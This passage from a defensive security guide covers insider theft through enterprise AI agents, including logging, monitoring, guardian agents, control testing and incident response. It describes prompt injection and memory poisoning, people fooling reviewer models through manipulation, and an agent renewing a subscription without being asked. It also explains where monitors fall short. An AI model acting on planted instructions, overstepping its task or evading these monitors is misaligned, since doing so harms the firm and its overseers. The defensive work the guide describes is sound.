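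| Every tool call, with its details and result | To tell a refusal from a tool that failed |
| Files opened and passages that searches returned | To know what the thief has learned, even if the agent sent nothing |
| Recipients, web addresses and upload destinations | To know where the documents went |
| Refusals, blocked calls and approvals, with the approver's name | To find earlier attempts |

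The result matters because an attempted theft and a completed one call for different responses. If the mail gateway blocked the message, the 12 acquisition files are still inside the firm.

The log can identify the documents an agent retrieved without containing another copy of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend logging each stage of a request. For searches, they suggest recording each retrieved document's identifier, source and rank, along with a hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone edits the document later, its hash will no longer match the one in the log.

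Storing the logs costs little. If each task produces ten entries of 2 kilobytes, the example firm's 40,000 daily tasks take up 800 megabytes a day, or 200 gigabytes over a working year. Connecting entries from different systems is harder. In DTEX's Salesforce simulation, Salesforce and Outlook would each have recorded an ordinary event. If the agent attaches the same task number to every call, and each system logs it, an investigator can find both events with one search.

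OpenAI describes three sources of logs. The access gateway records what the agent tried to do and with what authority. Software on the computer records the state of the machine at the time. Logs from the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can often show why the agent acted. A company with only the gateway's records will know that the agent sent a file but may not know what the user asked for.

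Neither the agent nor its users should be able to change or delete the log. Otherwise an insider could ask the agent to clean it up, as the employee in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario did with the firewall logs. The company also has to keep the log long enough to cover a slow attack. The Binance attackers spent about four months on the wallet team, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost the records from the start of such an attack by the time it ended.

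### Whose name appears in the log

According to DTEX, agents typically run under the user's account, which makes it hard to tell their actions from the user's. A log entry showing that the analyst opened a valuation looks the same whether she opened it herself, her agent opened it at her request, an outsider using her session told the agent to open it, or a hidden instruction in an email misled the agent into opening it.

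Giving the agent its own identity lets the firm tell some of these cases apart. In Microsoft's system for agent identities, an agent can sign in on a user's behalf, as itself, or through its own user account, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). When it acts on the analyst's behalf, the log can name both her and the agent. When it signs in as itself or through its own account, the file store records only the agent, so the firm has to check the agent's own log to see who gave the order.

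When an agent uses one person's credentials to serve other people, the log can attribute their misuse to an innocent person. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found several agents that held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network. If the finance manager's supplier agent works this way and a junior employee uses it to read the valuation, the file store's log will record the access under the finance manager's name.

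A separate agent identity still doesn't show whether a request came from the analyst or from an outsider using her account. The device and network address often do, for example when the request comes from a computer she has never used. If the outsider controls her laptop, both will match her usual ones, and the quickest check may be to phone her and ask whether she made the request. A call won't expose a malicious employee, who can invent a reason for it.

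### What DTEX could see and what it couldn't

DTEX's simulations with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, show how much monitoring software on an employee's computer can record. The researchers sent every command from a phone, so the software had no access to the prompts.

DTEX could detect that Cowork was running. The agent started a similar chain of programs in every simulation, and at each turn it checked the open programs for coding tools from other companies. DTEX saw no legitimate reason for this check and assumed that Anthropic was studying which tools its customers use. Whatever its purpose, the check makes Cowork easy to recognise.

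The software could also detect much of what the agent did in the browser. The Chrome plugin sent Anthropic's servers requests for the model to find particular buttons and fields in Salesforce. These requests describe the agent's steps and aims in nearly its own words, so an investigator could use them to reconstruct much of the missing prompt.

In the archive simulation, which probably ran without the plugin, DTEX saw a packed file go to Anthropic's servers but could not see which files the agent had read or packed into it. Windows also recorded its kernel, the core of the operating system, as the program that wrote the archive, although Cowork had written it. At the example firm, an investigator might learn that an archive had left the analyst's laptop without knowing whether it contained the acquisition papers. The file store's log would help if the agent had fetched the papers from there,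 but not if it had used copies she downloaded last spring.

In a summary of a workshop on these tests, DTEX concludes that agents change how work happens on a computer but not how well a company can observe it, though it concedes that prompts sent from a phone leave a gap in attribution. This is too optimistic for document theft, because an investigator most needs to know who asked for what and which files were taken, and DTEX's software on the computer could show neither.

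The supplier may keep records that fill some of this gap, since a prompt sent from a phone still has to reach the desktop. Before allowing Dispatch, the feature that relays commands from the phone, a company should ask whether its administrators can get those records.

DTEX also writes that recognising Cowork's chain of programs has high recall and precision, meaning that it catches most uses of Cowork and that most of its alerts are correct. However, this only shows that the agent is running, not whether it is being used to steal. That is enough for an alert in a company that bans Cowork. If the company has approved Cowork, honest use produces the same signal as theft, and DTEX warns that this makes detection less effective. It suggests comparing the activity with the company's policy, for instance a rule that only engineers may use Cowork and never with cloud services.

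### Fixed rules and normal behaviour

Companies already use two kinds of detection that they can extend to agents. *securing ai*, a page on Microsoft's community site, compares them. Data loss prevention applies a fixed policy to the data, the action and the destination, without assessing the person. Insider-risk software combines signals about one person over time, such as unusually large downloads, copying from several sensitive sites and an upcoming departure from the company.

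A fixed rule for agents might raise an alert when a task reads a confidential file and then writes to a new outside address. DTEX has a rule of this type, which links a file someone read to a later upload through Outlook. Such rules act immediately, and anyone can understand why an alert appeared. But they miss thefts that the rule's author didn't imagine, including one that uses an approved lawyer's mailbox. They also depend on the log, so the Outlook rule can't work when the software doesn't record which file the agent read.

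Comparing people with their own past behaviour can catch some of those thefts, because it doesn't need a description of the theft in advance. For example, an outsider using the analyst's account may search for subjects she never works on. But agents disrupt these comparisons. If her agent does 20 tasks a day and reads 30 documents for each, it reads 600 a day, as many as she opened by hand in all of last year. A detector based on her old habits would raise an alert on her first morning with the agent. So the firm has to build a separate baseline for normal agent use, which takes weeks.

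Even then, the method is weak for the six accounts on the deal team, because reading acquisition papers and mailing them to lawyers is normal for them. It also can't help much with new employees, including those hired under a false identity, because they have no past behaviour to compare with.

Microsoft lets companies combine the two methods. Its insider-risk software assigns each person a risk level, and the data loss prevention rules become stricter as the level rises. An employee at the highest level might be unable to share certain files outside the company, while colleagues at lower levels still can. This approach restricts few people at a time, but some will be honest employees who have handed in their notice and are copying files for their successor. Microsoft stresses that an alert "is not evidence that an employee has committed wrongdoing".

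### Comparing actions with the task

Software can also check whether the agent's actions fit the task it received. Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's executive vice president for security, argues in a post summarised in 24sata's *AI agenti mogu postati rizik za tvrtke i bez hakerskog napada* that companies need to know what an agent did, why it did it, and whether that fits the goal of the task.

This works well when the agent goes wrong on its own or follows hidden instructions. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

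Checking an agent's actions against the user's request fails against an insider for the same reason that approval prompts do. If an insider asks for the acquisition papers and the agent sends them, every action matches the request. The check becomes useful when the firm compares the actions with something the user didn't write. For example, the supplier agent doesn't need to open the acquisition folder, whatever its user asks. Similarly, if a request mentions a new outside lawyer, software could check whether that lawyer is on the legal department's list of people working on the case.

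### A second model that reviews sessions

A second language model can read whole sessions, including the request, the tool calls and the files, and flag those that look like theft. It could detect that a "brochure" contains a valuation, which no simple rule would catch. It could also detect repeated attempts to get around refusals, which Zhang and colleagues list as a sign that someone is misusing the application. A reviewer that reads only the last request would miss these attempts.

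Reviewing every task would probably cost little. If each of the firm's 40,000 daily tasks averages 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the total is 400 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of 25 cents per million, reviewing them all would cost $100 a day.

The thief can mislead the reviewing model because it reads text the thief wrote. NVIDIA reports that people routinely get past controls that use one model to judge another, through social engineering, gradual manipulation or misdirection within legitimate workflows. An insider who can convince the agent that a file is urgent for a lawyer may convince the reviewer too. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer facts that the user can't change, such as the protected list of eight people who may receive the papers, and by telling it to treat the user's explanation as a claim to check. OpenAI recommends using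 review models to raise doubtful cases with a person, and never as the only protection against something that must not happen.

### Microsoft's guardian agents

On October 19, Microsoft announced a larger version of this idea. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents it as an extension of Project Perception, the company's system of AI agents for security work. Nadim Abdo, who is responsible for identity and network access at Microsoft, argues that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. The controls have to be outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. The system works roughly like this:

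1. Sensors collect signals about identities, data, devices, networks, cloud services and the agents' own activity, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.
2. A component called Dynamic Agent Risk estimates how risky each agent is at the moment from its settings, the resources it can reach and the action it is attempting.
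3. Guardian Agents, which are themselves AI agents, investigate why the risk changed and recommend or apply a restriction.
4. The restriction can leave the agent able to read but not write, require a person's approval, isolate the agent or stop it.

Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains that agents are used as guards because a company may come to run thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, and its security staff could not look at every alert. People still write the policies and approval conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), they also keep control of consequential decisions.

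Microsoft uses the word "insider" for the agent itself, and it designed the system mainly for agents that stray from their work or follow hidden instructions. In Mynavi News's example, an agent that processes expenses reads a planted instruction in an outside document and tries to do something unrelated to expenses. An agent that steals on its user's orders is doing what it was told, but the signals about identities and devices could still reveal a hijacked account, for instance if the order came from an unfamiliar computer.

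Microsoft also says that a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee. This lets honest employees keep working when their agent goes wrong. But an outsider who has hijacked the account can still open folders and attach files by hand if the company restricts only the agent. When an alert suggests a hijacked account, the company should suspend the account as well.

Guardian agents also need broad permissions, which can include seeing every agent's activity and stopping any agent. They should be listed in the inventory with an owner, like any other agent. A second administrator should approve changes to a guardian's instructions, because an insider who could edit them alone might be able to make it ignore the theft.

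### Forty false alerts a day

Thefts are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 5 of the example firm's 10 million tasks a year are thefts. A detector catches 80% of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest tasks, so it raises:

5 × 0.80 = 4 true alerts

9,999,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Over 250 working days, that is 40 false alerts a day. The precision, which is the share of alerts that point to real misuse, is:

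4 ÷ (4 + 10,000) ≈ 0.04%

If a security analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the 40 daily alerts take nearly seven hours. The analyst would close about 2,500 false alerts for every real one, and after a few months would probably stop reading them carefully. The figure of five thefts a year is a guess, but nearly all the alerts would be false at any plausible number. Even with 50 thefts a year, only 0.4% of alerts would be real.

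The firm can add a second signal and raise an alert only when both agree. Suppose the second signal catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks, independently of the first:

4 × 0.90 = 3.6 true alerts

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alerts

3.6 ÷ 103.6 ≈ 3.5%

Now there are about two alerts a week, and one in 29 is real. The security team can investigate each one properly, including by phoning the account's owner. But the firm catches slightly fewer thefts, an average of 3.6 of the five instead of 4.

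### Why two signals are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that the two detectors raise false alarms independently, but they usually don't, because unusual but honest work looks odd in several ways at once. For example, when a new outside lawyer joins the deal, a team member sends confidential files to an unfamiliar address, perhaps late in the evening and in larger numbers than usual. A rule about new recipients, a comparison with the person's normal behaviour and a second model reading the session would all flag this.

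The table shows what happens to the 10,000 false alerts if the second signal agrees with more of them, assuming that it still catches 90% of the thefts:

| Share of false alerts that the second signal also flags | False alerts a year | False alerts a working day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.07% |

The firm can find out which row applies by running both detectors for a month without acting on them and counting how often both flag the same activity. In that month, the first should produce about 830 false alerts. If the second also flags 8 of them, the signals are nearly independent, and if it flags 80, the second row applies.

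Signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different sources. A detector that checks the request and one that checks the recipient list both depend on the task, but whether an analyst's account signed in from an unfamiliar computer has little to do with her task. Phoning her is even better for detecting a hijacked account, because her answer doesn't come from the log.

Watching fewer tasks can help even more than adding a signal. Suppose the six deal team members each run ten tasks a day that open the acquisition folder, or 15,000 a year in total. If one of the year's five thefts targets that folder, the share of thefts among these tasks is 133 times as high as among all tasks. The first detector alone would raise about 15 false alerts a year there and have an 80% chance of catching the theft, for a precision of about 5%. But the other four thefts would go unmonitored, which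 is acceptable only if their targets matter much less.

The firm can also reduce the time spent on false alerts. If a flagged task ends in a message, the mail gateway can hold the message and ask the folder's owner to approve it instead of alerting the security team. At 30 seconds per decision, 40 alerts a day take 20 minutes. An owner may wrongly approve a theft, but the message can't leave before somebody has looked at it, whereas an alert to the security team might arrive hours after the files have gone.

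### What tests of detectors show

Published tests rarely come close to these conditions. AgentGuardian wrongly stopped a tenth of the 80 normal runs in its test, a hundred times the rate assumed above. Even a detector that made no mistakes in 80 runs might not be good enough. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors in n runs, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. For 80 runs that is 3.75%, or up to 1,500 false alerts a day at the example firm. To show a rate below 0.1%, a supplier would need 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm. The firm handles that many tasks in well under two hours, so it can measure the false-alarm rate on its own work in a day or two. Few thefts will happen in that time, so almost every alert will be false.

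The share of thefts a detector catches is hard to measure because companies seldom publish records of real thefts. Many researchers therefore use the CERT insider threat dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to create. It contains made-up logs of sign-ins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB drive use at an imaginary company where a few employees commit scripted thefts. Synthetic data let researchers know who is guilty without exposing real people's private information. But a detector can learn patterns that come from the program that generated the data, and the imaginary employees don't use AI agents.

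The dataset also contains many more thieves than a real company. One widely used version simulates 1,000 employees, of whom 70 are malicious. Consider a detector that catches 80% of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | CERT version | Example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious | 70 | 5 |
| True alerts | 56 | 4 |
| False alerts | 9 | 20 |
| Precision | 86% | 17% |

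The detector has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate in both cases, but its precision falls from 86% to 17% because thieves are rarer at the firm than in the synthetic data. A buyer should therefore ignore precision figures from synthetic data, ask for the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, and work out the precision with the company's own numbers.

In the Trellix survey of security chiefs, 79% said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate, according to Help Net Security. The figure reflects their opinions, but it fits with DTEX's difficulty in finding out which files an agent had read.

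### Legal limits on monitoring staff

A company may not be allowed to collect everything in the table at the start of this section, or to let a second model read it. In the Trellix survey, 46% of security chiefs named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier, according to Help Net Security.

Employees may ask an agent for help with private matters, such as a letter about an illness, a complaint about their manager or a question about joining a union. A log of full prompts contains all of this under their names. OpenAI notes that prompts and context can help explain an action but can also create privacy obligations, and it recommends keeping only references and records of decisions where these are enough.

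In the European Union, such a log is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This has several practical consequences:

- The company needs a legal basis. Employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so their consent is rarely valid, and companies usually rely on a legitimate interest in security. They then have to show that the monitoring is necessary and that employees' interests don't outweigh it.
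- The company must tell staff what it records and why. It generally can't use a security log to rate their performance afterwards.
- It may keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A firm that wants to keep logs for a year should write down a reason, such as how long earlier intrusions lasted.
- Systematic monitoring of staff usually requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned, before it starts.
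- The company generally can't base a serious decision about a person, such as a dismissal, on automated processing alone.

The last rule also makes sense statistically, because at a precision of 3.5%, 28 of every 29 people the detector flags have done nothing wrong.

In Germany, an employer with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour. The EU's AI Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using one. A second model that scores employees' sessions with the agent could count as high-risk, so a firm should take legal advice before switching it on.

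Courts examine what employees knew about monitoring beforehand. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on an account he had opened at its request to communicate with customers. The company had banned private use of its equipment, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might monitor his messages and how extensive the monitoring would be.

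A firm can meet many of these requirements by dividing the log in two. Software can search basic records of every task, such as the tools, file identifiers and recipients, while the text of the prompts stays encrypted. Investigators can open a prompt only after an alert and with the agreement of a second person, such as the data protection officer. With about 104 alerts a year, they would read the prompts of roughly one task in 100,000. But the detectors then can't use the wording of requests. Letting a model read every prompt would still count as processing personal data, even if no person saw the text.

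Companies can also hide users' names until they need them. Microsoft says its insider-risk software replaces names with pseudonyms by default and limits who can see the cases. This protects people from curious colleagues on the security team. Pseudonyms work less well in small groups, since anyone who knows the members of a six-person deal team may guess who opened a file on a given evening. Hiding names also delays the phone call to the account's owner, so the firm should decide in advance who may reveal a name outside office hours.

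The duty to tell staff that the company records their requests to its agent is a small burden on the firm, because employees who know this have one more reason not to ask the agent for the acquisition papers.

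## Testing the controls and handling a suspected leak

A control can stop working without anyone noticing, as happened with the Copilot fault in early 2026. The example firm can look for such faults by staging thefts of harmless documents. It also needs a practised response plan, because a thief may still be signed in when the alert arrives.

### Preparing a safe test

The tester needs written permission from the head of security and the owners of the systems involved. Some AI suppliers restrict security testing in their terms, so somebody should read those too. The firm then sets up:

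- a test account with the group memberships of an ordinary employee, for instance in purchasing, and no administrator rights
- two dummy documents with invented contents and a "confidential" label, of which the test account can open only one
- an outside mailbox on a domain that the firm owns but has left off its list of approved domains

Each dummy document describes a project with a made-up name that appears nowhere else in the company. A summary will probably keep the name, so the tester can search for it in answers, messages and logs. If a control fails, only an invented document leaves the company, and it goes to a mailbox the company owns.

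### Four checks and their pass conditions

| Check | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Asks the agent about the dummy document that the test account can't open | Neither its text nor its title appears in the answer, and the log shows that the search didn't return it |
| Sending | Asks the agent to send the other dummy document, then a summary of it, to the outside mailbox through each outbound channel | Nothing arrives, and the log shows that a rule outside the model blocked each attempt |
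| Logging | Gives the log to a colleague who didn't see the test | The colleague can name the account, agent, document, recipient and result |
| Alerting | Repeats the sending check without warning the staff on duty | Somebody locks the account and phones its holder before a real document could have left |

The first two checks each need a comparison. An account with permission to open the first document should be able to find it through the agent. If it can't, the search index may not include the new file yet, in which case the check would pass even with broken permissions. For the second check, a harmless document sent to an approved address should arrive. If it doesn't, the apparent block may just be a fault in the mail connection.

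If the model refuses to send the message, that doesn't count as a pass on the sending check, because the message never reached the rule. The tester should then make the same tool call directly, with the agent's credentials but without the model.

To check the alerting, the tester should record when the attempt happened, when the alert appeared, when a person read it and when the account stopped working. The head of security should know about the test, so that nobody reports it to the police.

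The firm can't test every agent at once. Microsoft's ready-made Defender searches help it decide which to test first, since some find agents that can send mail to outside mailboxes or to recipients the model chooses.

### When to repeat the checks

Different changes affect different controls:

- A new tool or connection may add an outbound channel, so the firm should repeat the sending and logging checks.
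- A new model may refuse different requests and use its tools differently. The firm should repeat all four checks, and test any model that reviews sessions again if that has changed too.
- A new sharing setting, for a folder or for an agent, calls for the permissions check.
- A change to the approved recipients or the approval rules calls for the sending check.

The firm should also run the first two checks automatically every week, since a supplier can change its product without any action by the customer. Checks of the alerting system take staff time, so four a year may be enough. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), an industry group's guidance, recommends quarterly discussion exercises and hands-on drills in which the team measures its response times.

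### What a pass does not prove

Passing one test is weak evidence that a model-based control works. Microsoft points out in an article on AI incidents that the same prompt may produce a different result tomorrow. A control that fails one time in ten will pass a single test 90% of the time, ten tests in a row 35% of the time, and 30 in a row about 4% of the time. A fixed rule in ordinary software behaves more predictably, so one test per channel is usually enough.

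A passed test also applies only to the test account's permissions. An employee who has changed departments several times may have access that no test account has. The sending check doesn't cover documents sent to an approved recipient who is an accomplice, or text copied by hand.

### Stopping the agent's sessions

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the mail gateway stops the analyst's agent from emailing acquisition papers to an unknown address. Nobody knows yet whether the analyst, an outsider or a hidden instruction caused the attempt, but the first steps are the same in each case.

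The security team should stop the agent from working for the analyst's account and disable the account. Stopping the agent for the whole firm would interrupt about 5,000 tasks an hour, so it makes sense only if somebody may have altered the shared agent.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how administrators can disable a single agent or apply a rule that refuses tokens to a whole category of agents. One such rule stops people from signing in to agents, so agents can't act for them. Microsoft recommends first running these rules in a mode that only reports what they would block. A firm won't have time for this during a theft, so it should prepare the rule in advance. Agents built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio may have no agent identity, in which case administrators have to handle them as ordinary applications.

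Advice differs on whether to collect evidence before containing a leak. The Coalition for Secure AI lists forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping the ongoing harm first and says containment should be reversible. A firm can follow both by starting with containment steps that destroy no evidence. Disabling an agent keeps its settings, so the team can do that immediately. Resetting the agent's memory or wiping a laptop can wait until somebody has made copies.

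### Revoking the tokens

A new password may not lock a thief out. After someone signs in, Microsoft's sign-in service gives their applications access tokens, which open files and mail, and refresh tokens, which fetch new access tokens without another sign-in. Refresh tokens last 90 days by default in most applications. Whether they survive a password change depends on how the person signed in and which kind of application holds the token, according to Microsoft:

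| Action | Token from a password sign-in | Token from a sign-in without a password | Token held by a server application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User changes the password | Revoked | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Revoked | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| Administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |

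The last column matters for agents because an agent running on a server may hold this kind of token. Browser cookies from a passwordless sign-in survive every action in the table except the last. The team should therefore always revoke the refresh tokens explicitly, as well as resetting the password.

Revocation can take a few minutes, according to Microsoft, and an access token that the thief already holds lasts an hour by default. Some applications support continuous access evaluation, which can end access in near real time. Others issue their own session tokens, which the sign-in service can't revoke, so an administrator has to end those sessions in each application. Microsoft also advises disabling the user's registered devices.

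The team should then replace any other credentials the agent uses, such as those for its Salesforce connection or an access token that starts a ChatGPT workspace agent. If the suspicious account belongs to an outside lawyer with guest access, the company can't revoke the lawyer's refresh tokens, but it can remove the lawyer's access to the folder and ask the law firm to revoke the tokens.

### Finding what the thief left behind

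A task the outsider scheduled yesterday may run again tomorrow morning. The team should check the analyst's scheduled tasks, her agent's custom instructions, and the version history of any shared agent she can edit. It should also check for mail-forwarding rules and file links the agent shared, since an open link still exposes the document after the team locks the account.

An agent's memory needs the same check. The newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security* warns that an attacker can plant memories that influence an agent after the original conversation ends. The team should copy every suspicious task, instruction and memory before removing it, because each may show who wrote it and when.

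### Preserving the records

Investigators need to collect evidence from more than one system, because different systems hold different parts of it. A Microsoft playbook, described by TechInformed, warns that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Investigators have to get that text from separate Microsoft tools. The firm should find out during its logging check whether it has those tools and who may use them.

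The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the model's raw output, since the model may not produce the same answer again. The team should also suspend automatic deletion, ask suppliers to keep their records, and log its own actions and their times. It should not delete the disabled agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that disabling an agent in Microsoft's admin center does not delete it.

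### Establishing what was read and sent

The playbook's method, which Microsoft (2026) introduced in June, starts with who used the system, when, and through which service. Investigators then list the files the agent accessed and the data it may have exposed, and consider the alerts last. This order keeps one alarming alert from determining their whole account of what happened.

Microsoft's Copilot log helps with the list of files. Microsoft says the log can record each file's name and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed the file, whether the action succeeded, and any policy that restricted it.

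The size of the leak depends on the cause. Suppose the agent read 30 documents, including the 12 acquisition files, and the gateway blocked the only message it tried to send. If an outsider was using the account, the firm should treat all 30 as exposed, because the outsider could read the answers on screen. If a hidden instruction caused the message, the attacker saw nothing unless the agent also sent data through another channel. If the analyst did it herself, she was allowed to see the documents, but she may have copied them some other way.

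### Telling the three causes apart

| Evidence | Malicious employee | Hijacked account | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Asks for the documents, perhaps with a pretext | Asks for the documents, perhaps with a pretext | Asks for something else, and nobody requested the sending |
| Computer and network address | Usually familiar | Often unfamiliar | Usually familiar |
| Just before the theft | Ordinary sign-in | Phishing message, malware or new sign-in method | The agent read a web page, email or file containing instructions |
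| The holder's answer by phone | May deny it or offer a reason | Doesn't recognise the request | Recognises the request but not the message |
| Who else may be affected | Often nobody | Colleagues who received the same phishing message | Anyone whose agent read the same material |

The wording of the request is the best evidence for telling prompt injection apart from the other two causes. If the analyst asked for a summary of her mail and the agent sent out a valuation, investigators should check what the agent read in between. Copilot's log has a field that shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in a particular file. An empty field doesn't rule out an injection, and the playbook treats a similar flag for jailbreaks as a possible sign that investigators have to confirm.

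The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that an AI incident need not involve malware or a stolen credential. So a clean laptop and a normal sign-in are consistent with either prompt injection or a malicious employee.

Two other cases can look like one of these three. If a prepared link filled in the request, the log may look as if the analyst typed it herself, but her browser history should show that she clicked a link just before. If a colleague edited a shared agent's instructions, the request looks innocent, as it does with injection, but the version history should show the edit. When the hidden instructions are in an internal document, investigators should also find out who wrote it.

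The computer and network address help most with telling an employee from a hijacker, and Copilot's records include the address of the user's device, according to Microsoft. Suppose both causes are equally common, and that 70% of hijackers but only 5% of malicious employees use an unfamiliar computer. An unfamiliar computer then makes a hijack 93% likely:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93%

A familiar computer still leaves a 24% chance of a hijack:

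0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.95) = 24%

These percentages are guesses, but the asymmetry is realistic because some hijackers control the employee's laptop, so investigators should check it for malware before accusing anyone.

A computer's record of which program launched each process can also show whether an agent or a person carried out an action, according to DTEX, but it doesn't show who instructed the agent.

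### What the firm owes the employee

If an outsider hijacked the analyst's account, she is a victim. The firm should tell her soon, help her secure any private accounts the outsider may have reached, and restore her access on a clean computer. Her mailbox may contain medical or family information, so the breach may include her personal data.

If hidden instructions misled the employee's agent, she did nothing wrong, and the firm should warn colleagues whose agents may have read the same material. It should also tell the agent's supplier, which may be able to fix the weakness.

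If an employee probably stole the documents, the firm needs to consult an employment lawyer before confronting her, and she should have a chance to answer the evidence. Local law can set short deadlines for dismissal. In Germany, an employer who wants to dismiss someone without notice must do so within two weeks of learning the decisive facts, and must consult the works council first.

Until the firm knows the cause, it should treat the employee the same way whether or not she might be guilty. For example, it can send a neutral message saying that it has locked the account because of unusual activity. This avoids accusing an innocent person or revealing the evidence to a guilty one.

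### Notification deadlines

The Coalition for Secure AI notes that reporting rules differ by country and industry, and advises getting legal help. The main deadlines are:

| Rule | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies whose breach affects personal data under EU law | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
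| NIS2 (EU) | Larger organisations in critical sectors, after a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| DORA (EU) | Financial companies, after a major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware. Further report 72 hours after the first, final report a month later |
| HIPAA (US) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors, after a breach of health data | Affected people without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
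| SEC rules (US) | Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure, once the final rule is in force | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred |

All 50 US states also have their own breach laws. Several of these rules may change, so a lawyer should check the current text. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches.

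The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline includes nights and covers at most three working days. A company doesn't need to know the cause before it reports, because it can supply details in stages. But the cause affects what goes in the report, since a hijack may expose everyone whose data was in the analyst's mailbox, while an injection may expose only the people named in one message. In NIS2's early warning, the organisation must also state whether it suspects a malicious act.

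The GDPR may hardly apply to the acquisition papers, since they may contain little personal data, but other duties can be more urgent. The firm has probably signed a confidentiality agreement with the company it wants to buy. If the firm's shares trade on an EU exchange, the Market Abuse Regulation lets it delay announcing price-sensitive plans only while it can keep them confidential. After a leak, it may have to announce the deal as soon as possible, perhaps on the same day.

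### How the times compare

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| DTEX's archive simulation | 10 minutes |
| DTEX's Salesforce simulation | 24 minutes |
| Longest an access token still works after revocation, by default | 1 hour |
| Detecting an insider incident, in the Trellix survey | About 7 hours |
| Responding to it, in the same survey | About 8 hours |

An agent could have repeated DTEX's slower run 17 times before the average respondent noticed anything. The comparison is rough because the survey figures are estimates and cover careless mistakes as well as theft. The survey figures are fairly consistent, though. Respondents in the United Arab Emirates estimated 6.1 hours to detect an incident and 8 to respond, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026). DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* gives a much longer average of 67 days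 to contain an incident, perhaps because its figure includes more of the clean-up.

Faster detection alone won't make the response fast enough. Suppose an alert appears five minutes into the 24-minute run, someone reads it ten minutes later, and revoking the tokens takes another five. By then 20 minutes have passed, and the thief's access token may still work for up to another hour. The ten-minute run would have ended before anyone read the alert.

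Microsoft's warnings about risky agents may arrive even later. Microsoft lists all of them as "offline", including the one for an agent that signs in for a user whose account looks compromised. Datadog couldn't tell whether this meant that Microsoft hadn't fully enabled them. In Microsoft's reports on risky users, "offline" means that the software calculates the risk after the sign-in. Either way, these warnings can't stop a message that is already being sent.

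To protect the acquisition papers, the firm therefore has to rely on controls that act before a message leaves: narrow permissions, a deal agent with no outbound channel, a check on every recipient, and a second person's approval. An alert can protect the papers only if the gateway holds the message until someone has dealt with the alert.

The alerting check shows how long that hold should be. If the slowest of several drills took 50 minutes from alert to cancellation, a two-hour hold leaves a reasonable margin. A firm that needs seven hours to notice a problem would have to hold messages for most of a working day, so it would probably do better to require approval instead.

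Slower detection still helps against thefts that take days. An outsider might schedule a task that sends out one document every morning for 30 days. If the firm notices within seven hours of the first message and removes the task before the next morning, it loses one document instead of 30.
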